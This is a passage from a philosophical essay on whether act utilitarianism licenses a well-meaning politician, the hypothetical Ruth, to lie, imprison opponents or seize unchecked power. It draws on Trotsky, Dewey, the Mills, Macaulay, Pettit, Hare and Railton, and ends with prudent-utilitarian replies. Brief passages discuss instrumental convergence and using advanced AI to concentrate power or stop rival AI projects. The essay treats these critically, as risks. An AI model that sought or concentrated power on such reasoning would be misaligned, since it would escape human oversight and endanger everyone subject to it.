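People were already arguing about the crimes of Marx's followers in 1938. Leon Trotsky, who had commanded the Red Army in the Russian civil war, was in exile in Mexico while Stalin put his old comrades on trial. A commission led by the American philosopher John Dewey had investigated Stalin's charges against Trotsky and cleared him. According to New Politics, several writers who had once been on the anti-Stalinist left then asked how far Trotsky was responsible for crushing the 1921 sailors' revolt at the Kronstadt naval base. The New International (1938) published his reply to his critics, *Their Morals and Ours*, in June.

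The critics accused the Bolsheviks of believing that the end justifies the means. Trotsky replied that everybody believes it in wartime. He argued that anyone who wanted the Spanish Republic to defeat Franco had to accept a civil war, and that a modern civil war kills old people and children. He added that the government in Barcelona had deceived its own population to protect a session of parliament from bombing. He took full responsibility for a 1919 decree that allowed the Bolsheviks to hold army commanders' relatives hostage. He said it had led to hardly any executions, and that hundreds of thousands of people would have lived if the revolution had been less generous from the beginning.

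Trotsky wasn't a utilitarian, and he dismissed utilitarianism as "the ethics of bourgeois bookkeeping". He thought ends need justification as well as means. In a passage reprinted in Workers Vanguard's *On Revolutionary Morality* (2006), he says that from a Marxist point of view an end is justified if it leads to greater human power over nature and abolishes people's power over one another. Power is both part of his goal and a means to it. Revolutionaries have to seize power over people in order to abolish it, much as Ruth has to accumulate a fortune in order to give it away.

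In his reply to Trotsky, *On Their Morals and Ours* (1938, first published as *Means and Ends*), Dewey accepted more of this than Trotsky's other critics did. He rejected eternal moral truths and agreed that only consequences can justify a means. He also welcomed Trotsky's statement that a means is permissible if it "really leads to the liberation of mankind", but he thought Trotsky had not kept to it.

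Dewey distinguished two meanings of "end", the result an act actually produces and the result the agent has in mind, which he called the end-in-view. A builder's idea of a sound house helps him decide what to do, but the house will still be unsound if he uses rotten timber. Dewey wrote that "the end justifies the means" has a bad name because people let the end-in-view justify their methods and then see no need to find out what those methods produce. Their sincerity doesn't justify the methods, because that depends on what will actually happen.

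Trotsky had derived his means from class struggle, which he called "the law of all laws". Dewey compared him to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and so never checks whether it makes patients better. Even if class struggle were a law of history, it might not lead to everyone's liberation. There are also many ways to conduct a class struggle, and no one can deduce from the law which of them works. Dewey did not rule out class struggle as a means, but he wanted evidence about its results. In 1934 he had already called the Communists' methods "fatal to the very end" that official Communism professed, according to Public Seminar's *John Dewey's Encounter with Leon Trotsky* (2014).

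Trotsky intended to write a reply, but Novack (1965) says that other work prevented him. He could have argued that a commander under attack can't wait for a study of hostage-taking. Dewey had partly allowed for this by asking people to examine the consequences only as far as humanly possible. Trotsky would have had more trouble explaining how he knew that a harsher revolution would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives, since that revolution never took place.

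A utilitarian can accept everything Dewey says about means, because act utilitarianism contains no law about which methods produce the best results. If Ruth infers from "power serves almost any goal" that she must suspend elections, she is treating instrumental convergence as Trotsky treated class struggle, as a law that tells her which means to use. She should ask what has happened in other countries when leaders suspended elections, whether frightened scientists hide laboratory accidents, and whether a quarantine would work just as well. These questions have answers even if nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of extinction. If her measures don't make laboratories safer, she can't justify them by appealing to the 10¹⁶ lives.

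### Losses that nobody makes good

But if Ruth examined the evidence and found that imprisoning her opponents really would protect humanity, Dewey's argument would give her no reason to stop. John Rawls and Robert Nozick thought harming some people to benefit others could be wrong even when the forecast was correct.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls points out that one person may reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later. If she has a painful operation, she enjoys the better health afterwards. Utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if all its members were one person. But if Ruth imprisons a journalist for the sake of future generations, they get the benefit and he never gets his years back. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism does not take the separateness of persons seriously. His objection concerns the person who is harmed, whereas Williams's objection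 about integrity concerned the person who has to act. Rawls's objection is especially strong when the benefits lie in the distant future, because people who live a million years from now can't compensate the journalist.

Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treats rights as side constraints, which are not weighed against the good to be gained. He contrasts this with treating the protection of rights as a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "utilitarianism of rights" that could rank rights above any amount of happiness but would still allow some violations to prevent others. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless a police chief frames an innocent man, who will hang. A utilitarian of rights would have to frame him, since one violation is better than five, but the chief may not do so if the man's right is a side constraint.

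Utilitarians answer that the five are separate persons too. Each has only one life and will lose it if the chief does nothing. The chief can add up their deaths without imagining that they form one large person, simply by giving each of them as much weight as he gives the man he might frame. Ordinary governments also impose uncompensated losses. A quarantine may ruin a healthy shopkeeper to protect strangers, and few people think this alone makes the quarantine wrong.

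Side constraints can also look irrational. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked why, if killing an innocent person is so terrible, morality should forbid one killing that would prevent five others. It isn't enough to reply that the chief is responsible only for what he does himself. Suppose he poisoned five people yesterday, now regrets it, and can save them only by killing a sixth person for organs. Most people think he may not kill the sixth, even though he will then have murdered five people instead of one.

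Defenders of constraints, such as Thomas Nagel and Frances Kamm, reply that a right gives people the status of someone others may not use, however much good that would do, and is more than something to protect as often as possible. If the chief could frame an innocent man whenever that would save enough people, nobody would have this status, including the five. A utilitarian may answer that people would have a different and equally valuable status if others were always required to save as many of them as possible. Counting violations can't settle this dispute, because it is about what it means to respect people.

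Large future stakes also create a problem for people who think rights can give way in an emergency. Nozick left open whether it could be right to violate a constraint to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose we allow it when more than a million lives are at stake. Ruth's crackdown saves ten million lives in expectation, so it would be allowed, and the journalist is no better protected than under utilitarianism. We could instead require that the disaster be likely and that the violation have a good chance of preventing it. Ruth's one-in-a-billion improvement would then fail, no matter how many people might live in the future. This restriction is sensible, but expected lives would no longer decide the matter. A utilitarian who ignored very small probabilities could also reject the crackdown.

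### Harm done in the theory's name

Another complaint, which philosophers call the abusability objection, is that utilitarianism gives tyrants an excuse. Suppose a prime minister, Conrad, closes every hostile newspaper and tells the public that this will help humanity survive. He doesn't believe it, and the closures do more harm than good. Under act utilitarianism, what he does is wrong. The same closures are also wrong if Ruth orders them sincerely because of a mistaken forecast, though she may deserve less blame. Closing the newspapers is right under the theory only if it really would produce the most well-being. A critic who thinks it would be wrong even then is making an objection like Rawls's or Nozick's, which doesn't depend on the theory being abused.

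Conrad's lie and Ruth's mistake don't show that act utilitarianism is false, because people have misused most moral ideas. Slave owners appealed to the right of property, and governments have called wars of conquest self-defence. Mill remarked that any ethical standard will work badly if combined with "universal idiocy". If teaching act utilitarianism led to massacres, that would be a reason to stop teaching it, but it would count against the theory itself only if we accepted Hooker's publicity requirement.

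Still, we should be wary when someone says that a crime was only a misuse of his doctrine. Trotsky, for example, blamed Stalin's false trials on a new ruling class, not on Bolshevik morality. A paper run by German exiles compared Stalin's arrests of innocent relatives with Trotsky's own decree on hostages and called both barbarism. Trotsky answered that the purpose of the struggle justified his decree. He may have been right that his aims differed from Stalin's. But that difference would have been little comfort to a commander's wife taken hostage in 1919, who had no way to check what would eventually come of the revolution.

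Some theories are also easier to misuse than others. If the rule is never to torture prisoners, anyone who sees a prisoner's injuries knows that the guards have broken it. If the rule allows torture whenever it does the most good, an observer also has to assess the government's forecast, which is impossible if it covers the next billion years. So even a utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's figures has good reason to distrust anyone, including herself, who uses them to excuse a serious harm.

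She can also support punishing every official who tortures someone, even one who says he prevented a disaster. If he truly believed that millions of lives depended on it, he should be willing to go to prison. An official who tortures for other reasons would be less likely to take the risk. This works only if somebody can punish him, and a prime minister who has suspended elections and imprisoned her opponents may have little to fear from the courts.

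## Whether a benevolent person should hold such power

Suppose Ruth becomes prime minister, and Parliament lets her make any law and dismiss any judge. She uses these powers only to help people. Her forecasts are accurate, fewer patients die each year, and after ten years she cares about strangers as much as she did at twenty-two. We can still ask whether anyone, even Ruth, should hold that much power.

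### Bentham and James Mill on rulers

The early utilitarians distrusted rulers. Bentham called an interest "sinister" if it set an official or a profession against the rest of the community. *Utility and Democracy*, a history of his political thought, argues that he reached this idea around 1804 and that it changed how he understood politics. In an 1823 passage, reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Jeremy Bentham on how the interests of the many…*, he says that lawyers' interests are hostile to the interests of anyone who may need to go to court. A lawyer who also governs has two sinister interests.

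By the time he wrote his *Constitutional Code*, Bentham took it as an axiom that people generally care more about their own interests than about everyone else's combined. He concluded that an unchecked ruler will put himself first, and that only representative democracy could prevent this. He also proposed "securities against misrule", chiefly publicity. *Securities against misrule and other constitutional writings for Tripoli and Greece* (Bentham, 1990) recommends that even a monarchy like Tripoli adopt a charter requiring the government to announce its actions and its abuses, so that the public, which he called the Public Opinion Tribunal, could judge them.

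James Mill, Bentham's ally and John Stuart Mill's father, tried to prove that unchecked rulers will always abuse their power. In *Government* (1820), he starts from the claim that people take what they want from anyone weaker. He argues that we need governments to stop them, but that rulers, even kings, have the same nature as everyone else.

James Mill argues that a king would never have everything he wanted, because he would also want power, which Mill defines as security that other people's actions will conform to one's will. Almost anybody's actions could help or hinder us, so we always want to control more people, and to control each more completely. A ruler therefore never reaches a "point of saturation". This argument resembles instrumental convergence, which Omohundro and Bostrom described nearly two centuries later. James Mill adds that pain secures obedience better than pleasure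 does, so an unchecked ruler will end up terrorising his subjects. As evidence, he cites the West Indies, where otherwise civilised English gentlemen had enslaved people and treated them with appalling cruelty.

His remedy was to elect representatives for short terms. Suppose, with invented figures, that misgovernment gives a member of parliament 6 units of benefit for each year in office and takes away 1 unit for each year he lives under it as an ordinary citizen. Over thirty years, a man who serves for ten gains 60 units and loses 20, so he benefits from misgovernment overall. If he serves for three, he gains 18 and loses 27, so he is worse off.

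Part of James Mill's argument applies to Ruth, even though he assumes that rulers seek their own pleasure and she does not. Other people's actions affect everyone's well-being, so she can nearly always do more good if more people do what she wants. She would not use terror if the fear did more harm than the extra obedience did good, but she would have no other reason to leave anyone alone.

### Macaulay's reply

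In the March 1829 *Edinburgh Review*, the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked James Mill's proof, which implied that an absolute ruler would leave his subjects only the bare means of subsistence. Macaulay pointed out that hundreds of absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and doubted that even one had done this (*Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays; Vol. 2*). Mill had admitted that the Danes were as well governed under an absolute king as any people in Europe. He had concluded that experience was divided, so he should reason from human nature. Macaulay replied that when a fact contradicts a theory, we should give up the theory.

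Macaulay thought James Mill had left out half of human nature, since people also want others to think well of them. To show how easily proofs like Mill's go wrong, he constructed one himself. Rulers avoid what is painful to them, and their subjects' hatred is painful. Anything that hurts the people makes them hate their rulers, so no ruler will hurt the people. The conclusion is absurd, but Macaulay drew it from premises that Mill had published elsewhere. How badly a ruler will behave depends on how strong his various motives are, and Macaulay thought we could learn this only by studying actual governments.

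Macaulay found a similar gap in the remedy. If representatives are as selfish as James Mill believed, they could vote to extend their terms from one year to ten. James Mill had also denied women the vote because he thought their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. Macaulay asked why a king's kindness couldn't protect his subjects if men's kindness was enough to protect women. James Mill's position is inconsistent, but we can also fix that by giving women the vote, as the utilitarian William Thompson had argued in 1825. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, John Stuart Mill called the passage on women the worst paragraph his father ever wrote.

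A reply appeared in the *Westminster Review*, and Macaulay believed Bentham had written it. It argued that the Danish king wasn't really a despot, because the people who had supported him against the nobles could turn against him if he behaved like Caligula. It admitted that some people with unchecked power behave well, but compared relying on that to hiring wolves as nurses because one had looked after Romulus and Remus.

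Macaulay was right that nobody can deduce how every ruler will behave, but he wasn't defending despotism. He relied on fear of resistance and a sense of shame to restrain rulers, and these work best when people can find out what their rulers have done. If Ruth governs by a hidden morality, she can escape both restraints. The wolf comparison also gives voters a good reason to limit her power, since they can't tell her from Conrad. But it doesn't explain what would be wrong with her holding that power if they somehow knew she was good.

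### The good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill discusses the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He grants for the sake of argument that the despot would make good laws and appoint the best officials, but points out how much this assumes. The despot would have to know what was happening in every district, with only twenty-four hours in a day. Otherwise he would have to pick out many honest and able people to run the administration under supervision, and a few exceptional ones he could trust to supervise them.

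Mill says that if a benevolent ruler succeeded, one man of superhuman energy would run the affairs of a passive people. Few of them would think about public questions, because their conclusions would have no effect. "Let a person have nothing to do for his country," he writes, "and he will not care for it." He expects that people would also come to care less about one another.

Something similar could happen well before Ruth had absolute power. Imagine that she pays for a town's clinic and school and chooses everyone who runs them. The doctors are excellent, but attendance at council meetings falls because there is nothing left to decide. When she dies and her heirs lose interest, nobody in the town has ever drawn up a budget or settled a dispute about one. Mill similarly thought that the mild rule of Augustus had left the Romans too passive to resist Tiberius, and he concluded that a good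 despotism does more harm than a bad one in an advanced country.

Ruth could try to avoid this by allowing a free press and elected councils while keeping the final decision for herself. Mill thinks this arrangement wouldn't last, because public opinion would sooner or later oppose her. She would then have to give way, and so stop being a despot, or else suppress public opinion or face a permanent conflict. Even while the arrangement lasted, her people would know that they held their freedom "on sufferance".

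All of this concerns consequences, so a utilitarian can accept it without changing her theory. But she has to ask how large the harm is. Most people in a democracy take little part in government beyond voting every few years, and many would rather have a reliable hospital than help run one. Someone who thinks only pleasant experiences matter might expect a well-run despotism to produce more of them, at least for a generation or two. Mill's argument is strongest if developing one's abilities is a large part of living well, or if passive peoples do decline as he says. His evidence for the decline is mainly Greece and Rome, and Macaulay would have wanted more cases.

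### India

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill made an exception to this reasoning for "barbarians". He allowed despotism over them, provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He regarded Akbar, Charlemagne and Peter the Great as despots of this kind. Such despots had to make their own rule unnecessary, because people were entitled to liberty once free discussion could improve them.

This exception applied to his own work. In 1823, at seventeen, he became a clerk in his father's office at the East India Company, which governed much of India. He stayed for 35 years, drafted instructions to officials in India, and defended the Company when Parliament decided to end its rule. His father, James Mill, had been hired there soon after publishing a *History of British India*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mill had never visited India and claimed in the preface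 that this guaranteed his objectivity.

Both men could sincerely believe that the Company made Indians better off, but Indians had no vote in its government. If the reasoning in James Mill's essay was right, the Company's officials would plunder Indians unless somebody stopped them, and the people with the authority to do so were mostly in London. And if, as his son argued, people become passive and lose the ability to govern themselves when someone else manages their affairs, they are unlikely to learn self-government under a despotism.

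John Stuart Mill could answer that a despot can first establish order and then hand over power gradually. But his test was whether the despotism really improved people, and those who applied that test worked for the despot. India did not become independent until 1947, 88 years after *On Liberty*. If voters reject Ruth's health plan, she could similarly say that they aren't yet ready to govern themselves, and under her constitution no one could overrule her.

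### A kind master

Mill says that people under a restrained despot would still legally be slaves, even if their master was indulgent. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this thought into a theory of freedom. On his view, I am free only if I am not subject to anyone else's will, even a benevolent person's. If you have unchecked power to interfere with me, you dominate me, even if you never use it.

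The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone, although the law would let him whip them on a whim. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, these slaves have a good deal of it. Pettit and other "republicans", who trace their idea of liberty back to ancient Rome, think that the slaves have no real freedom and that the master wrongs them by keeping this power, however kindly he behaves.

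Ruth's people are in a similar position. A journalist can criticise her because she likes a free press, but he knows she could close his newspaper tomorrow, so he may flatter her a little. Republicans accept some kinds of power. A tax inspector interferes with people, but they can appeal to a court and vote for a different government. Ruth could remain prime minister without dominating anyone if she restored the courts' independence and held elections she could lose.

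A utilitarian can agree that unchecked power is bad and count the insecurity as a harm, since people reasonably worry about what the ruler might do. If there is a 2% chance each year that Ruth will turn cruel or a cruel successor will replace her, the chance of this happening within twenty years is about 33%. But a republican can change the example so that the slaves are certain their master will never change and his heirs will be just as kind. They then feel secure, and a utilitarian who counts only experiences has little reason to object.

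She could then deny that power does any harm if nobody uses it. Perhaps the example disturbs us because we know how real slave owners behaved. She could add that if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, my neighbours dominate me, since they could band together and rob me. Republicans can answer that the police would arrest my neighbours, whereas nobody would stop the master. But the police could join in the robbery. They very probably won't, and a utilitarian already takes such probabilities into account.

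This answer misses that the master claims a right to whip his slaves, and the law supports him, while my neighbours claim no right to rob me. The slaves can resent this even if he never touches them. Their complaint is about their status, like the one defenders of side constraints make. Adding up well-being captures it only if the slaves' wish to be free counts as part of their well-being. Even then, Ruth would weigh that wish against whatever good her power could do.

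### Power to avert a catastrophe

Ruth's best reason for keeping unchecked power is that everyone might die without it. Mill accepted a temporary dictatorship in "cases of extreme exigency", if the dictator, like the Greek lawgivers Solon and Pittacus, used all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom.

Carlsmith discusses several modern versions of this argument. The blogger Scott Alexander fears that unrestrained competition will destroy everything people value, because those who sacrifice other values for power tend to win. He wants a single "Gardener" to rule the universe for humanity's benefit, but admits that central control risks producing another Stalin. Bostrom describes a "vulnerable world", where catastrophe is certain unless governments become much better at policing people and cooperating. Yudkowsky thinks humanity's only hope may be for somebody to use artificial intelligence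 to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. He doesn't recommend burning all the specialised computer chips, but uses it as a rough indication of how much power this would take. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

He says it is very important to judge correctly which threats justify risking a dictator like Stalin, but he leaves open which ones do. He thinks people often argue about central control from their general sympathies, although the answer depends on the details of each case. He gives modest examples of justified control, saying that building biological weapons in a basement should be illegal and that governments may regulate nuclear weapons. If the same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence, he thinks we should accept similar controls on it.

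The comparison can be made more exact. Let the value of the future be 1 if humanity survives in freedom and 0 if it dies out. Let d be the risk of extinction if Ruth does not take absolute power, and e the risk if she does. Let t be the chance that her rule becomes a permanent tyranny, and L the share of the future's value that a tyranny would destroy. Taking power has the higher expected value if:

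(1 − e)(1 − tL) > 1 − d

The table shows how small t must be, assuming that Ruth could reduce the risk of extinction to 1%.

| Risk of extinction without her rule | What a tyranny would destroy | Chance of tyranny must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half the future's value | 18% |
| 10% | All of it | 9% |
| 3% | All of it | 2% |
| 100% | All of it | 100% |
| 100% | Twice its value, because life under the tyranny is worse than extinction | 50% |

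If extinction is otherwise certain, almost any ruler is worth the risk, unless she might create something worse than extinction. But Bostrom defines a vulnerable world as one that is certain to suffer a catastrophe, and Ruth would still need evidence that she lived in one. She also has to compare her rule with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing. Suppose the risk is 10% today but ordinary laws on laboratories would cut it to 3%. She should then take power only if the chance of tyranny is below 2%. Carlsmith's ban on biological weapons is such a law, and a country can pass it without a dictator.

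Tyranny is also one of the dangers she wants to prevent. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks such concentration among the world's most pressing problems, because a tiny number of people could use artificial intelligence to make all the important decisions about the future. A forum post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, is cautiously more optimistic. It argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances of all. The Swiss students became more selfish as they gained power, though none had anything like the security that the post imagines. Nobody has observed a ruler in those circumstances, so the theory is untested, and its first test might be irreversible.

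Ruth may say that she is protecting future generations, who can't vote. Macaulay similarly argued that each generation can plunder posterity much as an aristocracy plunders the people, and concluded that the "higher and middling orders", to which he belonged, were the natural representatives of the human race. People who don't exist yet can't contradict anyone who claims to speak for them, and they would have to live under any tyranny that lasted.

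Carlsmith points out that being willing to accept power if it came without ethical problems is very different from trying to become a dictator. A benevolent person might accept emergency powers that a parliament offered her but refuse to seize them. How long she would need them also matters, because a 2% chance of tyranny each year adds up to more than 9% over five years. Pittacus gave up his power after ten years, but the danger from engineered viruses will last as long as people know how to make them, and Ruth would decide when it was over.

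She could instead ask for a narrow power to inspect and close laboratories, with the power lapsing each year unless parliament renewed it. Her people would keep their courts and elections and would have to think about the danger themselves. Parliament might foolishly refuse to renew the power, and she would have to weigh that risk against the risk that nobody could remove her.

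## The utilitarian reply that the naive calculation is mistaken

Ruth has argued herself into lying to delegates, imprisoning opponents and considering whether to rule without courts. Each time, she thought she was applying act utilitarianism. Most utilitarian philosophers would say she applied it badly. They share her criterion of rightness, but they argue that someone who knew how often such plans go wrong would hardly ever expect to do the most good by cheating or harming people to gain power.

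### Aiming into the wind

Richard Chappell compares the naive utilitarian to an archer who ignores the wind, points her arrow straight at the target and misses. A better archer aims to one side because she wants to hit the target, though a spectator who knew nothing about wind might think she was aiming at something else. Similarly, a prudent utilitarian may keep a promise even though she first estimated that breaking it would do more good. She still wants to do the most good, but she has corrected her estimate for errors she knows such estimates contain.

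Ruth needs no extra moral rule to make this correction. Expected value depends on all her evidence, including what happened to other people who felt sure they had found a justified exception. Chappell thinks most of them were wrong. He concludes that if a rough calculation favours violating someone's rights, it is probably mistaken and the violation's true expected value is probably very bad. He quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's list of reasons for utilitarians not to calculate case by case, and two of them apply to Ruth. People's own interests distort their judgment, and even a justified exception sets a precedent that others will use to excuse unjustified ones.

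Chappell also answers Williams's complaint that a utilitarian finds no act unthinkable. It never occurs to a sensible driver to swerve into oncoming traffic, and Chappell thinks that violating rights for some vague greater good should normally be just as far from a prudent utilitarian's mind. Williams could reply that this utilitarian still avoids massacres for the wrong reason, but she would no longer calmly compare one massacre with another, as the utilitarian he described does.

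### A character that resists calculation

If Ruth has to recalculate every time she feels tempted, she will sometimes give in. In *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality* (1984), the philosopher Peter Railton describes an alternative, the sophisticated consequentialist, who is committed to living the life that does the most good but not to any particular way of making decisions. He may find that calculating often defeats its own purpose. For example, a timid employee who stops to deliberate about asking for a raise will lose his nerve, so he does better not to deliberate.

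Railton's main example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda and normally sees her every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, knowing that the fare would have done more good if he had given it to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan acted wrongly. But if Juan had been the kind of person who could stay at home and donate the fare, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and so would have done less good over his whole life. Juan should therefore keep his character, even though it sometimes leads him to knowingly act wrongly.

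Ruth could be honest in the way that Juan is devoted. She would refuse to deceive the delegates even when she felt certain that the lie would save lives, and on rare occasions she would be wrong to refuse. She would accept this because she would do less good overall with any more flexible character she could have.

Railton also gives Ruth a reason to doubt that she needs so much power. He accepts the idea Williams attacked, that people are responsible for what they fail to prevent, but he thinks this responsibility usually calls for supporting better institutions rather than setting out alone to save the world. If a country has a good public system of disaster relief, strangers who rush to the scene mostly get in the way. By the same reasoning, Ruth might do more for patients by helping to build a health service that works under any minister than by making sure she is always the minister.

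### The archangel and the prole

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare explained why such commitments have to be firm. He set out his theory in a lecture, *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978), and developed it in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. The archangel can see every consequence of every option, so he can work out the best act each time and needs no moral rules. The "prole", a name Hare took from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is the opposite extreme. He can't reason critically about morality at all, and relies on simple principles learned from others.

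Hare thinks that everyone is partly one and partly the other. At the critical level, when we have time and nothing to gain, we reason as much like the archangel as we can and choose the principles that would do the most good if people like us absorbed them. At the intuitive level, where we spend most of our lives, we follow those principles without reconsidering them. Hare's reason is that under stress we easily "cook" our reasoning to suit ourselves. A person in trouble can persuade himself that a lie would do him much good and others little harm, when the indirect harm is much larger.

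Hare compares choosing a principle with deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe crashes and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one on every journey, because a driver can't tell beforehand which kind of crash she will have. Similarly, a principle against hanging the innocent is meant for the cases that sheriffs actually meet. Hare thinks critics of utilitarianism overlook this when they invent a sheriff who can hang an innocent man and be certain that nobody will ever find out.

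Hare objected to calling these principles rules of thumb, because an engineer can drop a rule of thumb without feeling anything. He imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He is certain he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty. He says he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt, because guilt makes it hard for him to lie on the many occasions when he has only persuaded himself that he should.

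The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains the theory with two measures of a principle's value: observance utility, which is the good that comes of people doing what the principle requires, and acceptance utility, which is roughly the good that comes of their intending to do it. "Seize power only when that would do the most good" has a very high observance utility, since anyone who obeyed it would never seize power harmfully. But if those who adopt it are mostly ambitious people who are good at making excuses, its acceptance utility may be far lower than that of "never cheat to gain power".

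Williams and Mackie doubted that one mind can work at both levels. When Ruth is tempted to lie, she is supposed to feel that lying is out of the question while knowing that this feeling is only a device for producing good results. Hare answered that a general can think about tactics, the principles of war and the aim of victory at the same time. But a general drops a principle once he sees that it won't help him win, whereas Ruth has to keep hers precisely when she thinks breaking it would help.

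McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, adds that everyday principles conflict far more often than Hare supposed, so people have to use critical thinking frequently. This is a serious problem for a minister. If Ruth has promised an ally money that her patients need, her principles about promises and about patients conflict, and she has to calculate. Hare says that how far we should trust ourselves to do this depends on our knowledge of ourselves, and that people who trust themselves too far may become "fallen archangels". Ruth already thinks she will use power well, so she is unlikely to think she trusts herself too far.

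### How often a favourable verdict is right

A numerical example illustrates the prudent utilitarian's argument. Suppose that 1 in 100 tempting opportunities to seize power would do good, and that Ruth recognises 90% of the good ones but also approves 10% of the bad ones. These figures are invented, but they describe someone with fairly good judgment.

In 1,000 such opportunities, 10 would do good and she approves 9 of them. The other 990 would do harm, and she approves 99. She therefore gives 108 favourable verdicts, and the proportion that are right is:

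9 ÷ (9 + 99) = 8.3%

She is wrong 11 times for every time she is right. If every good seizure gains the same amount and every bad one loses the same amount, acting on her verdicts beats always refusing only if the gain is more than 11 times the loss. Railton says in a footnote that a way of deciding should be judged by the balance of gains and losses, not just by how often it leads to the right act.

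| Opportunities that would do good | Bad ones she approves | Chance that her approval is right | Gain needed, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 8% | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.11 |

In every row, she is assumed to recognise 90% of the good opportunities. Raising that to 100% would hardly help, because her approval would still be right only 9% of the time. She has to get better at rejecting the bad ones, which her own ambition and colleagues who flatter her make difficult.

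The second row matters because most of what Ruth did in her first twenty years was not a seizure of power. When an honest candidate wins an election, the chance that she will do some good is much higher than 1 in 100, and voters can remove her if she doesn't. A prudent utilitarian can therefore approve of much of Ruth's career, including the company and the seat in parliament, but condemn the false promise and the crackdown.

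### When the promised gain is enormous

A gain of more than 11 times the loss is easy to find if future generations count. On Bostrom's figures, Ruth expected her crackdown to save ten million future lives and cause 10,000 deaths. If she has only an 8.3% chance of being right, the crackdown still saves about 830,000 lives in expectation, so her unreliability makes almost no difference to the verdict.

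This changes if a mistaken crackdown is dangerous and not merely useless. Suppose that when she is wrong, she lowers humanity's chance of survival by one in ten billion, a tenth of the improvement she hoped for. Each mistake then loses a million lives, or about 920,000 in expectation, so she should refuse. If her mistakes are as large as her successes, the expected loss is more than nine million lives.

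Chappell gave a similar answer after FTX collapsed, when critics argued to him that a utilitarian should steal to fund research against human extinction. He replied that high stakes make it more important to choose well, but are not evidence that stealing is an effective way to raise money. He had no calculation to give the critics who asked for one, and he thought that demanding one repeated the naive mistake.

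Neither side can measure a change of one in ten billion. But power great enough to make extinction less likely is normally great enough to make it more likely too. Scientists may hide a laboratory accident from a prime minister who imprisons people, and other governments may prepare for war with her. Unless Ruth can explain why her mistakes would be so much smaller than her successes, she has no good reason to count the huge number only in favor of taking power.

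### The most optimistic of many

Ruth isn't the only well-meaning person with an opportunity to act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described the unilateralist's curse. Imagine that several scientists have accidentally created a dangerous virus, and any of them could publish the details. Each honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm. Even if most decide against it, the one with the most optimistic estimate will publish. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will be far too optimistic.

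Suppose ten ministers have Ruth's judgment and make independent errors, and any one of them could seize power even if the other nine decided against it. If seizing power would do harm, each has a 10% chance of approving it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When at least one approves, the seizure is beneficial only about 1.5% of the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone should be less willing to do so when others in the same position have held back. She can talk to them first, defer to the group's judgment or leave the decision to an institution. This would help Ruth a great deal. If she acts only when one colleague with equally good and independent judgment also approves, she will be right 45% of the time, because they rarely make the same mistake. If she requires two such colleagues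 to approve, she will be right 88% of the time.

These figures don't hold if the colleagues share her errors, which they may well do if she appointed them or they read only her newspaper. She needs people who would have told her if they disagreed, which is one reason not to imprison the opposition.

### Virtues and trust

In *Virtues for real-world utilitarians*, Schubert and Caviola (2023) try to describe how a utilitarian with ordinary human weaknesses should live. They recommend the virtues that would most increase the good people do: moderate altruism, concern for distant beneficiaries, a focus on effectiveness, truth-seeking, collaborativeness and determination. They want people to add these to ordinary virtues such as honesty and kindness.

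Some of this advice would have changed Ruth's life. Schubert and Caviola describe truth-seeking as resisting overconfidence and the habit of believing what suits us. Collaborativeness includes compromise with people who hold different moral views. They also say that the best charities do at least a hundred times as much good as typical ones, so a graduate who chooses well can help many people immediately, without a ministry. Other parts fit her plan rather well. Determination means patiently pursuing the greatest impact, and they tell young people who choose careers for utilitarian reasons to expect that impact to peak decades later. Ruth could have cited this to explain why she hadn't started yet.

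Schubert and Caviola give two reasons against harming people or breaking common norms to do good. If utilitarians were known to steal for charity, everyone else would spend money on protecting themselves. Utilitarians would also lose their good reputation, which would make them less able to help.

Psychologists have measured part of this second harm. In five studies, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett (2016) told participants how someone had answered a moral dilemma, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. Participants rated people who refused to sacrifice the man as more moral and more trustworthy. They also trusted those people with more money in a game where a player hands over a sum, which then grows, and hopes the recipient will return some of it. Bostyn and Roets (2017) repeated the work and again found more trust in people who refused.

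The distrust may be unfair. Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2018) used a similar dilemma, in which someone must decide whether to drop a person through a trapdoor, and compared people's answers with their behavior in economic games. Players expected those who refused the sacrifice to be more generous and trustworthy than those who accepted it, but they weren't. This hardly matters for Ruth, since delegates who wrongly distrust her still won't vote for her.

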